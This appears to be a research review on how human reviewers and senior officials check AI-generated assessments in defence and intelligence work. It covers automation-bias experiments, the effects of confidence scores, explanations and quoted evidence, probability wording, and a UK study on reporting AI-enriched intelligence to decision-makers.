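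In the first experiment, participants got 45.8 per cent of the questions right without the chatbot, 71.0 per cent with it when it was set to be correct, and 31.5 per cent with it when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong answers were ones that people tend to give unaided, and more than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were wrong, so some of those who appeared to follow it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure of the harm, and it is still large given that participants could choose whether to use the chatbot.

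Confidence may matter more to a senior approver. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent, against 65 per cent for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. An analyst who has worked with an AI may therefore give a less useful answer when an executive asks "How sure are you?" The analyst may also be less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate.

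Time pressure did not make people noticeably more deferential to the chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but people who consulted it followed about the same share of its wrong answers with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). Giving reviewers more time per report may not help much unless they use it for something other than rereading the AI's answer.

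Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* connected this research to the Pentagon's rapid adoption of language models. It reported that users rely on an AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The first experiment does not show that, because participants received no feedback and could only tell which answers were wrong by solving the problem themselves. The concern about the Pentagon is still reasonable, because people reviewing a draft report often get no feedback either.

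### When a person improves the result

Reviewers who miss errors may still be worth having. Testing this requires comparing how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together perform. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured all three. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

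On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

The average conceals two opposite patterns. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better of the two. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same design and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate in each task:

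| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. If they are right, an agency should test its analysts and a detector separately on the same images before letting the analysts overrule the detector. The analyst in the freighter case might make a good detector's labels worse but greatly improve a language model's account of the cargo.

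These scores are less useful for defence if they give every mistake the same weight, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects ten truck labels but prevents one strike on a hospital will score poorly. A state may also need a person in the process for legal reasons. The useful comparison is then between the person with AI and the person alone, and AI usually helps.

Later evidence has not changed the main result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of progress. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, makes that look less likely. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their first analysis. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.35. The margin of error for this shortfall overlaps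 with the one in the first analysis, so the update does not show that the shortfall has grown.

The update has its own weaknesses. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The analysis also leaves out work that has not passed peer review, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, the 2024 pattern implies that human review will more often reduce accuracy.

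Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the task may have differed from the rest in other ways. The finding fits the freighter case, where the analyst would have helped most by looking for evidence the AI had left out, rather than by giving a second opinion on the crates.

### Why accurate systems get less checking

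Older research suggests that people become less watchful as a system proves reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. When accuracy varies, people have a reason to keep checking the output.

This does not mean that the accurate system produces more undetected errors overall. Suppose that a poor system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its reviewers catch half the errors. In 10,000 results, 250 errors get through. A better system is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, but its bored reviewers catch only one error in ten. Then 45 get through. The agency is much safer with the better system, although its reviewers now catch five errors in 10,000 results and contribute very little. (These numbers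 are illustrative.)

Better AI advice sometimes leads to worse decisions because reviewers take less care. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used AI to help assess job applications. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI read the applications less carefully and made worse assessments than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

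Beck and colleagues tested for a related effect by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, but this had no meaningful influence on how people checked the next seven. Three examples may be too few to create a habit. Complacency would more plausibly develop over weeks, which a task with ten tables cannot reproduce.

Most of these experiments also use AI that is far less accurate than any an agency would approve. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and chatbot experiments, and in four of the seven scored tables in the emissions experiment. In the work on saying "I don't know", it was almost always wrong. Researchers use such inaccurate AI because they need enough errors to count. A participant might therefore meet an error every other minute, while an analyst might meet one a month. If Lyell and Coiera are right, the laboratory figures may overstate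 how many errors that analyst would catch.

### Professional reviewers

Experience might protect professionals from some automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts doing tasks that suited their work. Three other studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. Thirteen studies is a small sample, but it suggests that some apparent automation bias is just people who are paid by the task trying to finish.

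Expertise alone does not reliably protect reviewers from wrong AI output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms and said that they came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. The more experienced ones resisted better but were still misled. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites other research in which people gave too little weight to correct AI output.

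Language-model reports give professionals more to check than a single image does. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a system that answers scholarly questions with full citations. Only one set out to check whether the citations were correct, though others found wrong ones by accident. The experts were exploring a system rather than approving a report, and ten people are too few to establish a rate. The freighter's analyst, who opened all six cited documents, did more checking than most of them.

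There is little evidence from intelligence work itself. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews research on AI for investigations that use public sources. None of the papers it covers measured whether AI support made decisions more accurate, faster or better calibrated. Several showed that language models can draft a well-organised report with citations, but this is little help in judging whether an analyst would notice a false sentence in it.

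The aircraft and chatbot experiments tested one person at a time, so they cannot show what happens when an analyst assumes that a senior official will ask questions and the official assumes that the analyst has checked. An agency could test this without much difficulty. It could give analysts drafts about old cases with known outcomes, plant errors in some of them, and pass the analysts' summaries to senior officials for a decision. The agency would then learn which errors remained after each stage.

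### Where the experiments agree and conflict

In every experiment that planted errors, people accepted some of them, but the rates vary enormously.

| Experiment | When people saw the AI's answer | Wrong output they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | After giving their own answer | 8.3% (cadets), 18.2% (public) |
| Beck and colleagues | Before making a judgement | 18% (typing errors) to 69% (rule errors) |
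| Shaw and Nave | When they asked for it | 79.8% |

People accepted wrong output least often when they had already committed to an answer. That may explain the low figures, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the table to prove it. The aircraft figures also understate how often wrong advice changes a right answer, because some participants were wrong from the start and the AI agreed with them.

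The experiments mostly found that people who like AI catch fewer of its errors. Shaw and Nave found that participants with more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers. Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their 2,784 workers about their attitudes to AI about a week before the task, so that the questions would not influence the checking. Among those workers, the sceptics were more accurate. In the West Point regression, however, attitudes to AI made no significant difference.

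The sceptics in the emissions experiment also rejected more correct figures, and they scored higher in a test where most of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same habit could easily make them less accurate than their trusting colleagues, so the result does not show that agencies should recruit sceptics.

The results on incentives conflict more directly. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it had no meaningful effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants had an incentive for each question and learned immediately whether they had answered correctly. They became far more likely to override wrong advice, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), though wrong advice still reduced their accuracy. Beck and colleagues'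 bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. The immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment could also explain the difference, and intelligence analysts may never learn whether their assessments were correct.

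## Experiments on what reviewers should be shown

An agency may never be able to tell its analysts whether they were right, but it can choose what they see beside each result and in what order. Useful information makes people accept more correct results and fewer wrong ones. Much of what researchers have tried instead raises or lowers acceptance of both. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Splitting its advice into parts changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

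Few participants in these experiments were analysts, so the results are more useful for comparing displays than for predicting how many errors an analyst would miss.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score should help reviewers spend their time on the doubtful results. An agency can use the score to choose which results reviewers check, or show it to the reviewers.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people recruited online check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini model. A second AI, which searched the web for evidence, rated the same 1,918 sentences and got 87.7 per cent right, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people. The researchers ran this AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence, which roughly matched how often it was right.

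The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3 per cent of them. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

This method misses many errors. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of them were among the 280. Only random checks could have found any of the other 125 or so, because the AI was confident about them.

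Showing the confidence score to reviewers worked less well. Ten further experiments, each with about 72 people, used the less certain sentences. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw both the verdict and the AI's confidence did worse than unaided people. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm. Perhaps reviewers take even a low confidence score as mild support for the verdict.

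Showing people the AI's probabilities seemed to help in one of two smaller experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, but not in the other. In puzzles about patterns of shapes, people who saw the AI's probability for every possible answer corrected 37.5 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 16.2 per cent for people who read a written explanation. With 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. On law school admission questions, showing probabilities did not improve accuracy, and the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

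The AI's certainty may also affect reviewers' judgment. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. But *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly dismiss some confident accusations made by AI. A report that a freighter is smuggling missile parts is an accusation, so a high confidence score could make an executive either more or less likely to accept it.

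### Why a good explanation can mislead

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), the US Army Research Laboratory tested a language model's explanations on 320 people. Participants judged from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. They all saw the model's prediction, and some also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

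The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who read the neutral explanations followed the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also reports a three-stage experiment in which 27 students worked on shape puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, while their confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. The explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent.

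A language model can produce an argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot justify both the correct and the incorrect answer to each of 12 factual questions. It gave a fluent justification each time. When 308 people read these answers without links to sources, they rated the justifications at 5.52 out of 7 for correct answers and 5.51 for incorrect ones. The justifications therefore could not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but they still made readers more confident.

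Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that exposed the error, and people relied on those answers less. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

However, readers who already agree with a conclusion may not look for contradictions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), agreement with the AI's answer was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. Faulty reasoning can also make people reject a correct result. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the AI listed the features it had detected before classifying an object, and mistakes in the list seemed to have this effect. Letting people correct the list may reduce the problem.

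Explanations helped a great deal with the law school questions. People who read the AI's explanation got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected nearly half of its mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent for the others. One likely reason is that the question and explanation were both in words, so a reader could compare each step with the text. With shapes, the reader first had to translate the words into a picture. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

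Another option is to show reviewers the arguments on both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that they were unlikely to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The last column below follows from the paper's other figures.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
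|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 57% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's reasoning accepted many more correct answers and about the same number of wrong ones. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning increased false trust. People shown arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but with 25 people in each group, their advantage comes to about seven answers. In the Google DeepMind experiments, showing people two opposing AI arguments made no difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. Two-sided explanations are therefore promising, but these experiments do not establish that they help reviewers.

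### Evidence that is quick to check

A link or a quotation gives the reviewer material that the model did not write. In the experiment with 12 factual questions, Kim and colleagues also added links to some of the answers. The table shows the results for correct and wrong AI answers, and the average time per question.

| What people saw | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Time (AI right / AI wrong) |
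|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 33% | 78% | 63 / 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 22% | 83% | 65 / 63 seconds |
| Links | 27% | 68% | 74 / 83 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 20% | 77% | 78 / 86 seconds |

Links alone reduced both kinds of mistake. They added about 11 seconds when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, probably because some people found a conflict and stopped to resolve it. People often accepted wrong answers in every row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

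Adding an explanation to the links led people to reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. If the same rates applied to a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, then in every 100 results people would reject about six fewer correct ones and accept fewer than one extra wrong one. Leaving the explanation out would be worthwhile only if accepting an error did more than about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a correct result.

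The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which an agency cannot take for granted. People opened them only about a quarter of the time, and some treated their mere presence as a sign of quality. If the source is quoted on the page, reviewers don't need to click. In the Google DeepMind experiments, search results with word-for-word quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy on the least certain sentences, from about 69 to 73 per cent. Jain and colleagues found that the quotations helped when the AI's verdict was correct and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unaided reviewers when it was wrong.

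In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at checking facts with practice, and the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Experienced analysts may resemble this later group more than the first, so an agency should not assume that quotations will improve their accuracy by four percentage points.

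For the freighter, the most useful display would put the ship's name from the invoice next to the name of the ship in the image. A reviewer could compare them in two seconds. A paragraph explaining why the invoice supports the missile theory would take longer to read and might not mention the name. Neither display would reveal the uncited port record, because links and quotations lead only to documents the AI selected.

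### Track records

An overall score for a system's past performance can encourage people to trust it when they shouldn't, even though a performance record should help them decide how far to trust it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a chart of the AI's past performance probably led people to rely on it more even when it was wrong. The West Point cadets' response to an "extensively tested" adviser also suggests this risk.

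People seem to learn more from watching a system succeed and fail. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates known only by nicknames. An AI could answer some questions on its own unless the team muted it. Teams muted an AI mainly because of its recent mistakes, and eight of the nine scored more points than they would have without muting. They gained 79 per cent of the points that muting with perfect foresight would have gained them.

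However, 73 per cent of the muting came too late, when the AI could already have lost the team points. The players also learned the correct answers within moments. Analysts could get similar experience from old cases with known outcomes. A day watching a detector fail on snowy images might teach them more than earning a certificate.

None of these experiments compared showing reviewers an overall accuracy figure with showing them the accuracy under conditions like those of the case under review. The arithmetic is a strong reason to show the second figure, but how reviewers would use it is unknown.

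### Second opinions

In another part of the trivia tournaments, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. Teams working with AI did better than either the people or the AIs alone. In 5.5 per cent of cases, they found a right answer that neither the people nor the AIs had given at first.

The most trouble arose when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. The team then failed to take up a correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time, and stronger teams were especially prone to this. When humans and AIs disagreed, choosing between their answers by the model's confidence did little better than chance. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues in the question helped people to abandon wrong answers. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, and the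 presence of quotations was not a good guide to whether the AI was right.

Second opinions from people can be more reliable, but they take a lot of labour. In a follow-up round of the Google DeepMind experiments, individuals who saw quotations judged the least certain sentences correctly about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the same people was right 84.5 per cent of the time. Each vote combined the judgements of five or six people who spent about four minutes each, so one sentence took more than 20 minutes of work. Spending that long would be reasonable on a claim that could start a war, but not on each of a thousand detections a day.

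These people worked separately. An analyst who reads a colleague's approval of a report before reading the report itself is not giving an independent second opinion.

### Judging first, giving reasons and planting errors

Reviewers who must record a judgement before they see the AI's answer have their own view to compare it with. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which this and similar procedures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such procedures failed.

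The drawback of judging first is that people defend their first answer. In the three-stage puzzle experiment, students who were least confident in their own answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 82 per cent of the time, while the most confident switched 36 per cent of the time. Sticking to a first answer protects reviewers from bad advice, but it also leads them to reject good advice. Judging first also means doing some of the work twice. An analyst can describe the crates in a minute before seeing the detector's label, but cannot read forty documents before opening a draft meant to spare them that reading.

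Requiring a written reason should force reviewers to look for something specific, though the closest evidence comes from tests of related procedures. In *Engaging with AI*, reflection questions about the AI's suggestion prompted people to examine its reasoning. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected less often when each rejection took extra work, so an agency that wants reasons should require them for acceptances as well as rejections.

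The reason must also describe a check that could have failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden faults. They often missed these faults but were very confident, partly because they ran general checks that could not have revealed them. In the freighter case, "Sources checked" would be a poor reason because the analyst did check the sources. "Ship's name compared on all six documents" would be a better reason because that check would have caught the mistake.

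Planting known errors measures how many mistakes a reviewer catches, and it might also keep the reviewer alert. To test AI systems that review scientific papers, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, but the first set proved too easy. The researchers then also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Defence reviewers also need to be tested on missing information, because the port record was left out rather than misstated.

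That test did not count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted them by including a clean copy of every paper, and it spread the errors over several copies so that no copy had an unnatural number of them. An agency's test would also need clean reports, or it might reward a reviewer for rejecting everything.

Both of these tests used AI reviewers, so they cannot show whether planted errors keep people attentive. Planted errors also add work. If a unit reviews 1,000 results a day at ten minutes each, adding 20 planted ones takes another three hours and 20 minutes of review time a day. Reviewers who know about the practice may also reject more correct results. Someone must keep a list of the planted results and remove them before they reach a commander.

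### Probability words

Readers may not apply the official American definition of "probably". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones, and for severe consequences than for mild ones. The rarity of missile parts as cargo could therefore lower the probability a reader infers from "probably carrying missile parts", while their danger could raise it.

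"Possible" is the least reliable of the common probability words. In the benchmark studies used by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, people took it to mean about 37 per cent on average, but they were split, with some putting it near zero and others near 50.

Training does not seem to solve the problem for analysts. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes an experiment by Dhami, Witt and De Werd that compared words with visual displays of uncertainty in intelligence analysis. Analysts responded slightly better to differences in wording, but were inconsistent with every format.

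That finding comes from other researchers, as do all the results in the laboratory's report. The report also cites a medical experiment in which an AI flagged cases that experts were likely to disagree on, and the experts then reviewed more of those cases. Dreslin and Baweja only propose a study, in which they plan to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them AI outputs that express uncertainty in different ways. The interviews had not taken place when the report came out in July 2025. They would show what analysts understand and prefer, but measuring accuracy would require a controlled experiment, which Dreslin and Baweja suggest as later work.

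Using a language model to choose the words adds further problems. Petridis and colleagues had 19 models assign numbers to 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher values, including about 51 per cent for "possible". An analyst who uses a model to turn a colleague's "possible" into a number may therefore get a higher number than the colleague meant.

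A model that interprets a word correctly may still use it inaccurately. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of the values that people give to 115 expressions and used it to score the wording of two models' answers. In seven of eight tests, the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, on school mathematics, GPT-4o's wording did worse than chance, so its more confident phrases tended to accompany wrong answers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers 55 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the language.

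Developers can adjust either the probability a phrase stands for or the phrase the model uses. Duan and colleagues calculate each phrase's probability from how often the model was right when it used that phrase. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), the model's measured confidence determines which phrase it uses. An agency could use its official scale to match phrases to confidence levels. Designers have also explored visual signs of uncertainty for AI-written summaries in intelligence work, as in *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025).

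Until an agency has tested such a method on its own material, it is safer for analysts to replace the model's probability words with their own. The executive can then ask the analyst who chose "probably" what it was based on.

### A cover sheet for an AI-based assessment

The one-page sheet below is based on these results. Its entries show what an analyst might have written about the freighter after comparing the ships' names and finding the port record. The names and figures in them are illustrative. "Supported" means an experiment found an improvement in accuracy, "mixed" means results conflict, and "indirect" means the evidence concerns something similar.

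The experiments tested these items separately, but the Google DeepMind results show that useful information can stop helping when shown with something else. An agency should therefore test the whole sheet on old cases first. The sheet deliberately leaves out the AI's explanation and exact confidence score.

| Line on the sheet | Entry for the freighter | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, as a number | About 28 per cent likely to be carrying missile parts | Indirect: people give the same word different values (Petridis and colleagues) |
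| Quoted evidence, beside what it must match | Invoice names the *Marisol*; this ship is the *Marisal* | Supported, though less so for practised reviewers (Jain and colleagues; Kim and colleagues) |
| Best evidence against, including documents the AI did not cite | Port record lists irrigation pipe | Mixed for two-sided arguments (Palod and colleagues; Jain and colleagues); lacking for uncited documents |
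| Analyst's view before seeing the AI's label | Long crates, contents unclear | Mixed (*AI Watchdog*) |
| Error rate in similar conditions | Three in ten "canister" labels wrong in tests, where half the crates held canisters | Lacking: the arithmetic supports it, but these experiments did not test it on reviewers |
| Why a person reviewed this result | Detector's score was below the agreed limit | Supported for choosing what to review (Jain and colleagues) |
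| Other reviewers, and what they saw first | Two colleagues, who saw the image but not the draft | Supported for votes of five or six people (Jain and colleagues); lacking for smaller groups |
| A check that could have proved the report wrong | Compared the ship's name on all six cited documents | Indirect (*Looks Fine to Me*) |
| Unit's record on planted errors | Caught 12 of 20; wrongly rejected 3 of 60 clean reports | Lacking: the tests used AI reviewers (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*) |
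| What the AI produced | Image label and first draft | British rules require it; Marusich and colleagues cite evidence that such labels reduce trust, which may not improve accuracy |

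## What analysts and senior officials say they need to know

That cover sheet is based on the experiments, but its intended readers have their own views on what it should include. The fullest British record of those views is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes all-source assessments, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study to find out how analysts should present AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers.

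### Thirty interviews and an invented election crisis

The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. Thirty people took part in interviews and focus groups, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In a tabletop exercise, 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies then discussed an invented crisis about election security. They received assessments supposedly based on the output of a classifier, software that sorts material into categories. The researchers had made up both the classifier and its output, though such a system was technically plausible.

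The study examined how much technical detail officials needed before they would rely on a report containing AI-generated intelligence for a high-stakes decision. It covers decisions by ministers and the most senior civil servants. It leaves out battlefield decisions, intelligence from allies and deliberate tampering with AI systems, so it is a better guide for senior officials than for a commander choosing targets.

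The officials examined the AI-based findings much more closely than is usual for other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that a person could understand. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes. They thought an AI finding could justify opening an investigation but could not on its own justify high-stakes action.

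It is reasonable to trust AI more on events than on causes, because an analyst can often check whether something happened but may never establish why. But that trust is a poor substitute for knowing the error rate, because most alerts about rare objects can be false. Classifiers don't explain causes, so the officials were presumably judging AI's ability to do so without an example to assess.

Their request for corroboration is better justified, because independent evidence helps no matter what is wrong with the software. But Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saved. Sources that AI has not touched may also become hard to find once software translates the intercepts and chooses which documents an analyst sees. Even a source that a person can read may be the wrong one. The officials would probably have welcomed the invoice in the freighter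 case as corroboration, but it belonged to another ship.

### Who should weigh the error rates

The study makes the body that produces the assessment responsible for evaluating technical measures. That body's analysts must find out how accurate the AI is and allow for its limits in their judgements. Participants generally agreed that the finished report would then rarely need to say more than that AI had been used. One interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it.

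Under this rule, the analyst on the freighter report could not have left understanding the detector to the data scientist, and would have had to learn its error rate before writing "probably". The executive would still have read three sentences, but they would have been based on a sounder judgement. The rule only works if someone can explain the figures to the analyst, so the study also recommends having technical experts available while analysts are working.

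Hughes and colleagues would not label every use of AI. If an AI tool only helped to corroborate a source, they think mentioning it might burden readers or lead them to give the tool too much weight. They asked for official guidance on when a label is needed. British defence rules now require a label on anything AI helped to make.

Their method simplifies technical uncertainty at each stage. An analyst might start with a model's precision (the share of its alerts that are right), its recall (the share of real cases it finds) and details of its training data. The analyst reduces these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency. Those become one "statistical confidence" rating, which helps the analyst choose a phrase from the Probability Yardstick and write the accompanying statement of analytical confidence.

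Models with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. As an illustration, suppose two detectors each examine 1,000 crates, of which 100 hold canisters. The first misses 50 canisters and raises no false alarms. The second finds every canister but wrongly flags 50 other crates. Both are 95 per cent accurate, and if they perform this way every month, they are equally consistent. Yet an alert from the first detector is always right, while one from the second is right only two times in three. A single rating for each model would not show how far to trust an alert, which is the one fact the executive needs, so analysts should rate each kind of result separately.

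The National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, reports that confidence levels confuse both analysts and readers, partly because agencies define and use them differently.

### Layered reports, briefings and accreditation

The officials in the exercise also had very different levels of knowledge. Those with technical expertise led the conversation, and the others were left out of parts of it. One official, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". A minority asked for more detail, such as how the model had been trained and evaluated and where people had used it before.

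Hughes and colleagues therefore propose layered reporting. The main report should always make sense to a reader with no technical background, and a technical annex should be available on request. This would spare most readers a page of statistics. But an official who doesn't know what an error rate is is unlikely to ask for the annex that contains it, and the freighter's executive did not know that anything was missing. The main report should therefore probably include the most important figure.

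Hughes and colleagues also propose short, optional briefings immediately before major decisions that depend on AI-enriched intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, which supports the National Security Council, would arrange them, drawing on government scientific advisers. Participants in the exercise considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room. One said they could not make a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". Hughes and colleagues cite the Covid-19 pandemic as a warning, because the official inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with basic statistics and charts.

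Unlike an annex, a briefing lets the executive ask what "validated" means. The expert would have to bring the analyst along, though, since someone who knows the detector well may never have seen the invoice. Making the briefings optional is riskier, because a busy official who finds the subject intimidating can skip them. According to the study, briefings may become unnecessary as officials grow more comfortable with AI. But comfort is the wrong test, because in several of the experiments on explanations, people became more confident without becoming more accurate. It would be safer to stop the briefings once officials can explain what the error rate means for their decision.

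The third proposal is a central accreditation programme, which would check that models meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency and come with a record of known biases. Each organisation would then assess whether a model suited a particular problem, using a method accredited by the programme. When the study came out, the British government had no agreed minimum technical requirements or accreditation process for AI.

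The division makes sense because a model that is good at one task may be useless at a similar one. The study also cites research in which models' performance fell over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data drifted away from the training data. An accreditation certificate should therefore include an expiry date and the test conditions. Without them, it may reassure officials much as the words "extensively tested" reassured the West Point cadets.

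The remaining proposals were about training. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy would work out what analysts needed to learn, and decision-makers and their staff would get basic briefings on AI and how organisations test it.

### What the government has adopted

The UK government committed to very little in its public response to the study. In *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, published with the study on 23 April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee welcomed the study in a joint foreword but did not endorse particular recommendations.

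Hughes and colleagues' first recommendation was that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, should give them standard terms for describing AI's limitations and set the threshold for mentioning AI at all. The post exists because of the Butler Review of 2004, which found that several official judgements before the Iraq war had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them.

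PHIA does not appear to have published guidance specifically about AI. In March 2025 the UK government published an overview of PHIA's two general frameworks for uncertainty, the Probability Yardstick and the confidence ratings. According to the overview, analysts use words because numbers might look too precise, since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. A detector's test results, however, are quantitative. An analyst who knows that 37 per cent of such labels are right still needs to know how far that figure should determine the phrase in the report. The study called for PHIA to answer this sort of question.

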